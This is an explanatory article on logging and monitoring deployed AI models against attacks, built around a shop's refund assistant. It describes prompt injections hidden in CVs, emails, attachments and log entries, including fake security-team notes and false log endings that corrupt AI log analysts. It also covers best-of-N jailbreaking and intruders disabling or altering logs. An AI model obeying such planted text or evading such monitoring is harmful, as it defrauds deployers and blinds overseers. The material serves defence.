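# Monitoring and logging during attacks on deployed AI models

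## Why deployed models are monitored for attacks

A deployed model is an AI model that users or other software can reach, together with the servers, accounts and tools around it. Usually, a provider runs the model and sells access to a second organisation, the deployer, which builds a product on it, such as a shop's help desk or a coding assistant. Once the product is open to the public, some people will try to make it do things that its owners forbid. Providers and deployers therefore keep records of what passes through the system and examine them for signs of attack. Most of the methods come from computer security and are more than forty years old, but attacks on AI models are new in that they may require only ordinary sentences.

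### The parts around the model

Suppose an online shop's customer-service assistant runs on a model rented from a provider. The assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day at about 2,000 tokens each (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about two billion tokens in total. It also has a tool that issues $50 refunds.

A customer writes to a shop to complain that a parcel arrived broken. The shop identifies the customer by their account. Its software adds standing instructions and relevant documents, such as the order record and returns policy, to the message and sends everything to the model's provider. The request includes an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify and bill the shop. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another.) A gateway, the server that receives all requests, checks the key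 and enforces limits on volume. Classifiers, separate automated systems that label a request or response as harmful or harmless, may screen both the incoming message and the model's answer. If the model outputs a tool call (a structured command) to issue a refund, the shop's payment software carries it out.

An attacker can target any of these parts, and how much an attack matters depends on what the model is connected to. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent (a model that acts through tools) that can write to a database.

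### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is an ordinary user typing into a text box. Jailbreaking a chatbot without tools gets the attacker forbidden text, but jailbreaking the shop's assistant could get them money.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads that divert it from what its user or operator wants. Some writers, including Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, also use the term for instructions the user types directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey it. More recent attacks look more like office correspondence than commands. OpenAI's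 *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company. The email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and told the reader's AI assistant that it had authority to send an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked the assistant for research on the day's emails.

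In a distillation attack, the attacker copies a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of queries without authorisation and training another model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. The sample prompt that Anthropic printed, a request for data analysis with transparent reasoning, could have come from any analyst, and a provider can detect the campaign only by comparing accounts. Even then, the provider may see only a fraction of the traffic. According to a US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), these laboratories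 and three other Chinese companies deliberately spread their operations over several providers and platforms.

An attacker who steals an API key can use the victim's access at the victim's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals suspected of being affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

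The retail chain had no part in the deployment. In attacks on third parties like this one, the attacker uses the model as a tool, and neither the provider nor the deployer can easily see the harm. The attacker may even have their own account. Anthropic also describes an espionage operation that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The company judged the operation consistent with Russian state activity and found more than 20 organisations among the targets, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

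Attackers can also break into the serving systems by conventional hacking. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list exposed endpoints (network addresses that should not be open to the public), tampered model files and vulnerable software packages among the weak points. These break-ins are a particular problem for monitoring because an intruder with enough control of the servers can alter the logs or turn off logging.

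### Logging, monitoring and blocking

Logging means recording requests, responses, tool calls and system events. Monitoring means examining live traffic or logs for signs of attack and raising alerts. Computer scientists have long distinguished the two. In *A Model of Security Monitoring*, Bishop (1989) separated recording information from analyzing it, which he called auditing. Blocking means stopping a request, response or action before it takes effect.

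If someone is draining the shop's refund budget, its engineers can use the log to work out when the first false refund went out, which accounts received the money and what the attacker wrote. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *When the Playbook Breaks*, a guide to AI incidents by security consultants, that without such a record nobody can establish what happened, when it started or how far it spread. However, a log does not stop an attack, and engineers cannot later add information that the system did not record.

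If an attacker tricks a shop's AI model into granting false refunds, monitoring helps staff find out sooner. An alert only raises a suspicion, which may be wrong. The refunds will also continue if the alert doesn't reach someone with the authority to act.

Blocking a suspected attack saves a shop money immediately. But the shop has to decide on the evidence available at that moment, often a single message, so it will turn away some honest customers and let some attacks through. The attacker also learns from the block which attempt failed. If the shop doesn't keep logs, it may never learn that the same person came back ten minutes later with better wording.

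### From audit trails to prompts

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) is an early and influential account of how to find misuse in usage records. It came from a study for a client with large shared computers. The client already kept audit trails, but derived them from accounting data and sent most of them to its data-processing staff. Anderson argued that better access controls would make audit trails more necessary, because they would be "virtually the only method" of detecting actions that are "authorized but excessive".

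Anderson sorted people who misuse a system from within by how hard they are to catch. A masquerader uses someone else's password, which produces extra activity, perhaps at unusual hours or in unusual volumes. A legitimate user who abuses their own access is harder to spot, and Anderson conceded that small abuses, such as printing Snoopy calendars, would probably escape any statistical test. A clandestine user has enough control of the machine to work below the level at which activity is logged. These categories fit AI services rather well. Someone using a stolen API key is a masquerader, a jailbreaker with a paid account is a legitimate user, and an intruder on the model's servers may be a clandestine user.

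Anderson's method was to establish a normal range for each user's behaviour and look for departures from it. Dorothy Denning turned this into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). In her design, software builds statistical profiles from audit records and flags departures from them, on the hypothesis that security violations involve abnormal use. SRI International, the research institute where she then worked, built a series of such systems. *The Future of Misuse Detection*, a retrospective in *Communications of the ACM*, traces them from statistical profiling in 1983 to later versions that added explicit rules. It also lists false alarms and missed attacks among the field's widespread problems.

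These systems examined logins, commands and file accesses, which, unlike prompts, have a fixed meaning to the machine. David C illustrates the difference with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs the form's contents as a command. Language models offer no equivalent guarantee, because they predict the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the operator's instructions from anyone else's. Banning known phrases also does little to help, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

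According to OpenAI, even smarter filters that screen incoming text do not usually catch fully developed prompt injections, because the task has become as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. Older network defences may miss an attack entirely. When an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, Meghnagi and colleagues note, the network records it as another successful API call. The operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* obtained the models' protected reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users, by manipulating interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

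This change weakens Anderson's approach less than it weakens the banned-phrase list, because a program can count refunds without understanding the complaints behind them. Each of the attacker's conversations may read like an honest complaint even when the hourly number of refunds is far above normal.

### Why hardening is not enough

Developers have had some success hardening systems so that attacks fail, but hardening does not replace monitoring, because a significant amount can still get through. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, to find holes in the company's browser agent before criminals do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, on early evidence, that the company's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest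 by around 90 to 99%. If the same cut applied to the 16 million exchanges of the earlier campaigns, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would still get through. Even the lower figure is more than DeepSeek's whole share of those campaigns, which was a little over 150,000.

No major developer promises complete resistance to attacks. OpenAI expects some attacks on AI browsers to persist, according to Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas...*. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Both companies have an interest in lowering expectations of their products, but David C, who works for a government agency that sells no models, takes much the same view of prompt injection. If some attacks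 will succeed, monitoring is needed to find out which ones did. David C notes that failed attempts can also give early warning, since an attacker usually has to refine a method before it works. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* accordingly combines model training and safeguards with detection and enforcement.

Fixed limits on what the model can do are another defence, and they work even when the model is fooled. OpenAI compares an agent to a human customer-service worker who can hand out refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so a separate system caps what any one customer can receive. People disagree about whether such limits make elaborate monitoring unnecessary, but an employer relying on a cap alone would not know if someone were working around it.

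### The stages of an incident

Now suppose an attacker finds a way to get one refund from the shop's assistant every ten seconds. The shop loses $300 a minute, $18,000 an hour and $432,000 a day. If each refund takes one request, the attack accounts for 8,640 requests a day, less than 1% of the traffic. At first, nobody at the shop knows that the attack is happening or how it works.

An incident is an attack, or a credible suspicion of one, that needs a coordinated response. The response has six stages: notice, confirm, contain, decide, fix and review.

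The shop might notice the attack through an automated alert on refund totals, or because an accountant questions the refunds. To confirm it, staff check whether the refunds have an innocent cause, such as a lorry-load of damaged goods. On a busy day they must also triage alerts, sorting them by likelihood and seriousness. Containment limits the damage before the cause is fixed. Here the shop could suspend the refund tool and leave the assistant answering questions. Meghnagi and colleagues stress the importance of being able to cut off a single tool connection within minutes, because a team that can't do this may have to take the whole service down.

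Then someone has to decide how serious the attack is, whether the containment goes far enough or too far, and whom to tell. Engineers must find the vulnerability, fix it and test that the fix has not broken anything else. In the review, the team turns what it learned into new monitoring rules and tests.

Real incidents seldom follow this order. An hour spent confirming an attack costs the shop $18,000, so it may well suspend the tool on a strong suspicion and investigate afterwards. A distillation campaign can run for months, and observing it is useful in itself. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and saw the lab redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

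Monitoring also varies with the defender. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's outline of how its investigators handle misuse of Claude, includes an attribution stage, in which they identify who is behind the activity where the evidence allows. A provider facing a state-backed group or a rival laboratory has good reason to want to know who the attacker is. The shop can stop its losses without knowing this, provided it can tell the attacker's requests from everyone else's.

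## What to record before an attack happens

When the shop's engineers find that somebody is draining the refund budget, they will ask who is doing it, when it started, what route the attacker used, what input the model received, what it did, and who else has used the same method. The log should be designed to answer those questions. It also has to be fairly complete, because engineers can't count on reproducing the attack. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so investigators have to reconstruct an AI incident from its records.

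### From questions to fields

Investigators need the customer's account, the API key and the network address to find out who sent a request. Any of these can be misleading. For example, a request made with a stolen key looks like it came from the key's owner, and an unfamiliar network address may be the only sign that it didn't.

To work out when an attack happened, engineers need the time of each request and the version of anything that the company deploying the model or its provider might have changed, above all the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every message). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations in May 2025 after a change to its system prompt. Without a record of prompt versions, an engineer could mistake such a change for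 an attack, or the reverse. A request for one model may also reach another. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for naming log fields, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered.

The attack's route to the model is harder to establish. In a prompt injection, the malicious instructions may be in a document rather than the customer's message, so the log should list every document the model received. Some assistants also keep notes between conversations, and an instruction planted in those notes can take effect in a later conversation. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the public ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, advises recording the source of every change to these notes.

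ATLAS also has an entry called AI Telemetry Logging, which recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it recommends also logging the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. The entry says that logging can discourage attackers who want to stay hidden, but it cites no evidence for this, and logging would only discourage attackers who know or suspect that it exists.

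Some logs record only the outline of these events, such as that a tool ran at 09:42 and succeeded. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, counts a log as recording content only if it includes the inputs and results. From an outline, the shop could learn that the assistant used the refund tool, but not that it paid $50 on a particular order. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to share the model's written reasoning, which could show how a prompt injection succeeded. The shop may never see this reasoning if its provider withholds it, as OpenAI does.

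The last things to record are the checks that the request passed, including the classifier scores and the person or rule that approved the refund. Scores are worth keeping even for requests that the classifier let through. Lowering the blocking threshold may help if the attacker's messages all scored just below it, but not if they scored the same as honest complaints.

### One fraudulent refund

Suppose the attacker attaches a document to each complaint, and text hidden in it persuades the assistant that the shop has already approved a refund. The shop's record of one such request might look like this:

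| Field | Recorded value | What investigators learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | req-7f3a91 | Which records elsewhere belong to this event |
| Conversation identifier | conv-2208 | What came before this message |
| Time received | 14 November 2026, 09:42:10.318 UTC | When it happened, and whether it was the first |
| Account | cust-58120, opened the previous day | Who asked |
| Key and network address | Key no. 3 (website chat); address on file | By which entrance the request came |
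| Model requested and model that answered | The same version in both | Whether a change of model played a part |
| System-prompt version | support-41 | Whether the trouble began with the shop's own update |
| Customer's message | Pointer to stored text: parcel arrived broken | What the customer asked for |
| Documents supplied to the model | Order 90417; returns policy 12; attachment with fingerprint 9c41e0 | What else the model read |
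| Classifier score | 0.08, with blocking at 0.80 | Whether the screening noticed anything |
| Tool call and arguments | Refund, call 01: $50, order 90417, card fingerprint c19e4 | What the model tried to do |
| Approval | Automatic, under refund rule 2 | Who or what allowed it |
| Tool result | Paid, payment reference 66310 | Whether the money left |
| Response | Pointer to stored text: refund confirmed | What the attacker learned |

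No single field shows who else used the method, so investigators search all the other records for something distinctive from this one, such as the attachment's fingerprint, or hash. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it is the same for identical files. If 9c41e0 appears under 45 other accounts, the shop has probably found most of the operation. An attacker can defeat that search by altering one character in each copy, which changes the whole code. Investigators would then have to search the stored text for similar wording or look for refunds to the same card.

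Logs for agents that carry out long tasks need a few more fields. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes an audit record that ties each tool call to the session, the step of the agent's plan and the capability token, a credential that sets what the agent may do. An investigator could then list the calls that used a given permission after the plan changed. Meghnagi and colleagues also ask what the attacker could have reached, whether or not they touched it, and recorded permissions help answer that.

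### Joining the records

The fields in the table come from several systems. The gateway has the key, the address and the time of arrival. The shop's application has the system prompt, the documents and the tool calls. The provider has the model's version and perhaps the results of its own safety classifiers. The shop's cloud account has records of which machine called which service and who changed the settings.

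To link the records that different systems keep about a message, the gateway generates a long, random identifier when the message arrives, and every later system copies it into its own records and passes it on. One message can set off several model calls. For example, a model handling a refund request may output the refund command in one call and write the reply in a second. Each step therefore gets its own identifier under the shared one. Engineers call the steps spans and the whole chain a trace. The gateway should ignore any identifier that comes from outside, because an attacker could give a thousand requests the same one.

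Commercial services leave some of this work to the businesses that use them. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes the log entry for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Each entry includes an identifier for the request and the identity of the caller, but for the shop the caller would be its own server in every entry. Bedrock fills in every field automatically except an optional set of labels. The shop can put its own request identifier there and use it to trace a Bedrock entry back to a customer.

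Once the logs are joined, an investigator can start from an accountant's query about payment 66310 and find the tool call, then the request, the account and the attachment. The attachment's fingerprint then identifies other accounts that sent the same file. Records without a match are also useful evidence. A refund with no matching request suggests that someone reached the payment software by another route. A model call that appears on the provider's bill but not in the gateway's records may come from a stolen key, since a thief can call the provider directly.

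### Break-ins around the model

Attackers steal credentials from the servers around the model. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into three such systems: LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to model providers; RAGFlow, which finds documents for models to read; and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The intruders wanted credentials and, on LiteLLM and Kestra, computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Nothing in the account suggests that they had to manipulate a model with prompts, so a log of prompts alone would probably have missed most of the activity.

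On the LiteLLM gateway, the best evidence was the operating system's record of which program started which. It showed that the gateway, which normally routes requests, had begun launching command shells and Python scripts. Microsoft calls this the earliest high-value lead. The recorded commands also showed that the scripts took provider keys, the gateway's master key and the database password. The intruder then used the password to copy database tables holding model settings and the keys the gateway had issued.

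The earliest sign of the attack on RAGFlow was in the network records. The server fetched a web address that the attacker had supplied, but no new program started, so process records alone would have looked normal. Several days later, the attacker was running code on the server. Records of file changes then showed hidden code in the application's start-up path, which sent away a copy of each provider key that an administrator entered. A team that replaced its keys before removing this code would have exposed the new keys too.

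On Kestra, the attacker defined a malicious workflow and later saved the stolen data in Kestra's own storage, which left fewer files behind. To find that data, investigators would need the application's records as well as the operating system's.

The system had cut off some of the RAGFlow command lines in Microsoft's evidence, but the investigators could reconstruct the activity from the sequence of programs and file changes. They could not tell which vulnerability had let the attacker run code, because all the likely candidates operate inside one server process and look alike from outside it. More detailed application logs might have shown which one it was.

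After keys are stolen, only the provider's or cloud account's records can show their use. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports an October attack in which someone distributed a tampered version of LiteLLM that harvested credentials. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS logins could reach. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes sustained attacks over 90 days on decoy AI servers run by the security company Wiz, so Microsoft's cases were not isolated.

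### How logs fail

AWS Bedrock's invocation logging is off by default. OpenTelemetry advises toolmakers to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and recording tool arguments and results is also optional. A team can therefore install a logging tool that records times and token counts, then discover during an attack that it has none of the text. Turning logging on may still leave gaps, since Bedrock logs calls to one of its endpoints but not identical calls to another. Engineers should test coverage by sending a harmless request containing a unique phrase through every route and checking that each log receives it.

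Tool calls are particularly easy to miss because, as OpenTelemetry notes, application code often runs tools directly. It encourages developers to add logging by hand where automatic logging misses these calls. For refunds, the safest place to add it is the payment software, which handles every refund regardless of which program requested it. The shop can also compare totals each night. If it paid 8,640 refunds and the assistant's log contains 8,000, it needs to account for the other 640.

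Clocks on different servers drift apart. If the payment server's clock runs 30 seconds behind the gateway's, refunds will appear to come before the requests that caused them. With a false refund every ten seconds, an investigator who matches records by time will pair each request with a refund issued about three refunds after the correct one. The shop should synchronise its servers to a common source, record times in UTC and match events by request identifier. Recording when each record reaches the central log also helps, because a machine whose records all seem to arrive early or late probably has a bad clock.

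An intruder may try to tamper with the log. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* describes a rule that raises an alert when someone removes or changes Bedrock's logging settings. Such a change can send the records wherever the intruder chooses. The page recommends letting only a few administrators change these settings and checking each alert against planned changes. Existing records are still exposed, because Bedrock delivers logs only to storage in the same AWS account, which an intruder may control. The shop should therefore copy them continuously to a separate account, where its servers can add records but not alter or delete them.

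A hash chain makes tampering visible. Each record includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks every later link. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the chain, so the shop must regularly send the latest fingerprint somewhere else. An intruder can still stop new records from being logged or write false ones. An alert that triggers when payments continue but log entries stop helps detect missing records.

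Logs also capture secrets, such as passwords that customers paste into chats and API keys that appear in badly written error messages. The logging software should remove these before it writes the record, leaving a key's ID or hash so that investigators can still search for it. Card numbers need a hash computed with a secret key, because an attacker could otherwise hash every possible card number and look for a match. For live services, OpenTelemetry recommends storing conversation text separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a pointer to it in the main record.

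If a secret gets through anyway, it needs to be revoked as well as deleted. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a configuration file that the company had published by mistake in May. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the master key inside it, and the attacker used that key.

### When an AI reads the log

Many security teams now use language models to sort and summarise their logs, and attackers write part of what those models read. *LogJack* (2026) explains that when a user's input causes an error, the application typically copies that input into the error record. A model looking for the cause of the error then reads the attacker's text, which can contain a prompt injection aimed at the defenders. *LogJack* tested guardrails from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with an open-source classifier, and found that log formatting defeated all input-side detection.

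In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how hostile text in log entries affects an AI analyst. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each condition, 120 of them malicious, and added one of four kinds of hostile text to the malicious ones. The analyst had to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. Text posing as a note from the security team succeeded 68% of the time when the analyst had no defences. Marking the log text as untrusted data cut this to 15%.

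Summaries were the weakest point. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a false verdict, corrupted 96% of them without defences and 27% under the defence that worked best against it. The model usually left the attack out or played it down instead of calling it harmless, which is harder for a supervisor to catch. Across all tasks and attacks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the strongest defence. Both averages understate how often the other attacks succeeded, because they include a disguised order that failed every time.

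The experiment used one small and now old model, gpt-4o-mini, and no real traffic, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The same weakness underlies all prompt injection, so newer models may share it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend labelling where each field came from, making the model cite the fields it relied on when it gives a verdict of harmless, and treating its output as advice when the stakes are high. The shop can go further by having ordinary software add up the refunds, because a note claiming that the fraud team approved them cannot change the total.

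### What storage costs

OpenTelemetry gives high storage costs as one reason for leaving out text by default. For the shop the sum is small. A request of 2,000 tokens comes to about 8 KB of text, at roughly four characters a token:

1,000,000 requests × 8 KB = 8 GB a day

8 GB × 30 days = 240 GB, before tool data

If plain cloud storage costs 3 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping 240 GB costs $7.20 a month. A searchable log service costs more, but even at 50 cents per gigabyte ingested, the month's bill is $120. The attacker in the running example steals that much in 24 seconds. The shop also spends far more on the model itself, since two billion tokens a day at an assumed $1 per million cost $60,000 over the same 30 days.

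Agents can need much more storage than this estimate, because their software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 8 KB, logging every prompt in full stores 8 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 10.2 MB, although the task produced only 400 KB of new text. A million such tasks a day would fill 306 TB in 30 days and cost about $9,200 a month to keep at the same 3 cents per GB. Storing each message once and pointing to it afterwards reduces that to 12 TB and $360. Images and video take more space, so a company that handles many of them needs a separate estimate.

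Storage is therefore rarely the main cost. Engineers' time is likely to cost more, because they have to connect every tool to the logging system and keep those connections working through each new release. The shop also has to protect the customer text it stores.

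## How long to keep prompts and who may read them

The shop must decide how long to keep its customers' messages, and its provider must decide how long to keep the shop's traffic. Keeping text longer gives investigators more to search, but also leaves more private text that employees, courts or thieves might read. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposing positions on this in the summer of 2026, but by November they were offering rather similar compromises.

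### Why investigators need old traffic

Some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same prompt hundreds of times with small changes, hoping that one version gets through. Suppose each version has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

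1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A system that keeps prompts can detect that one account has sent nearly the same request 300 times, a pattern that a filter misses if it discards each message after checking it.

Other attackers spread their work over several sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each request in such an operation may look harmless by itself.

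Investigators also need old traffic when they learn of a new attack method. The shop's engineers had no reason to look for hidden text until they found it in the attachment on 14 November. With 30 days of records, they can search back to 15 October, but they will miss any attempts from September, which may have been clumsier and easier to trace.

If an attack began 25 days before anyone noticed it, a shop that deletes records after 30 days will start to lose the first evidence five days into its investigation. The shop should therefore suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an attack, at least for the accounts involved. Anthropic makes a similar exception to its own 30-day limit for data under a safety investigation.

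Whether 30 days is long enough depends on the attack. A 30-day store would have held a complete record of the criminals who used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, if someone had begun looking within about nine days of their last request. It would hold only part of the record of a distillation campaign that runs for months. Anthropic argues that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", but does not explain why that period should be 30 days.

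### The dispute of 2026

Thirty days was already a common retention period. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of businesses' API use for up to 30 days, and these logs may contain prompts and responses. The dispute concerned customers who had negotiated an exemption called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses.

On 9 June, Anthropic withdrew that exemption for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. Anyone using either model had to accept 30-day retention, even if they used it through another company's cloud. Customers who needed ZDR could keep it by staying on older models.

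Anthropic wanted to store conversations so that it could study jailbreaks. It believed that some would always succeed, so it planned to make them narrow or expensive and to shut down the successful ones quickly. Later in June, when a US government directive forced it to suspend both models temporarily, Anthropic defended the retention rule but admitted that it "carries real costs for us with customers".

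Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally understood why retention helped security, but many found it difficult to use models that required it, especially in regulated industries.

On 19 August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it said would find patterns of misuse across requests without ending zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called it a competitive wedge. At that point, OpenAI was still testing PSP with early customers.

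Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in September after consulting more than 100 customers and a body whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR for internal business applications.

Anthropic still requires data to be kept for at least 30 days by default, according to *Covered Models*, its list of models under the rule. It added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change by making it sound as if Anthropic had dropped the rule entirely.

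Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (2026) that Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and is due to follow on Microsoft's. OpenAI's documentation now lists ZDR with PSP as an option for customers who have OpenAI's approval for ZDR, set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

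### How the two designs work

Under EFS, prompts and responses go into storage that the customer sets up in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. Automated systems then scan a rolling window of the traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

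When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report, reads the conversations in the customer's own storage and tells Anthropic what it found. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

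PSP works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that examine related interactions in the customer's storage. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees with the decision can check its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

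OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models, after notifying the customer in writing. It may then store the customer's text in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, where employees may not review it unless the law requires them to. It may instead keep the text that its classifiers flag and let employees read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Customers with ZDR therefore have strong protection, but cannot assume that it will cover every future model.

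In both designs, software has to read the customer's text to find attacks, so it must be able to decrypt that text. Holding the encryption keys lets the customer cut off this access. In OpenAI's general system for customer-held keys, OpenAI's servers encrypt the data with one key, then encrypt that key with a second one, which the customer holds. To read the data later, OpenAI's software must send a request to the customer's key service to decrypt the first key. The customer can make the data unreadable by refusing these requests, but the software can read what it stores as long as they are allowed.

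The promise that no employee will see the text therefore depends on how the provider runs its software. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discusses technical guarantees that could reduce the need to trust the provider. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area that the machine's operators cannot inspect, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Appeals are difficult because, if OpenAI blocks an account over an alert, its staff cannot check whether the alert was right unless the customer shows them the conversation.

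### The case against keeping text

Some businesses cannot let an outsider read their data, however trustworthy the outsider is. Anthropic's customers cited privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, all subject to rules about who may see them. These customers accepted that human reviewers were useful for confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms, but they wanted the reviewers to be their own employees, who already have the necessary training and clearance.

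Providers limit reviewers' access to stored prompts. By default, no one at Anthropic can read conversations stored under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Microsoft has described a process in which an AI model may check flagged prompts first, and people review some of the cases where the automated result falls below the required confidence level. These controls make snooping harder, but they do not give a provider's reviewers the right to see a law firm's privileged documents.

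Storing text also creates paperwork for the businesses that use a provider. Businesses told Anthropic that when they added another company to the list of those holding their data, they had to notify all their customers and update contracts.

A promise to store data in one country may not cover all data or processing. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region for stored content, but for Canada, Japan and several other regions, it may process the content and hold it temporarily elsewhere. The regional setting also excludes account data and usage statistics. CX Today recommends that buyers ask which jurisdictions can access the infrastructure, who holds the encryption keys, and whether "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts.

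Finally, stored conversations can leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported it, but others could have found it first. Deleting logs sooner would reduce the damage from such a mistake, though it would not prevent one. At 8 GB of text a day, the shop would expose 240 GB under a 30-day limit and about 2.9 TB if it kept everything for a year.

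Anthropic counters with cases in which attackers stole business customers' credentials. This is its best argument for monitoring ZDR customers, who are mostly established companies with little reason to attack anyone, because a bank's good reputation offers no protection if a thief is using its key. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's gives the number of attacks that single-request checks missed and monitoring across requests caught. The argument that retention helps is convincing in principle, but outsiders cannot tell how much security each extra day adds.

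### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks. Article 19 requires a system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, sets a different rule. The provider is whoever supplies the high-risk system, so it may be a recruitment-software company that rents its model from someone else. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system.

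A tool that scores CVs would normally fall under these articles, but the shop's refund assistant probably would not. The Act does not generally require a log to contain the full text of every prompt, so a company could often meet the six-month duty by keeping a record of events and deleting conversations much sooner. It could not rely on a model provider's 30-day store, which would hold only the most recent month.

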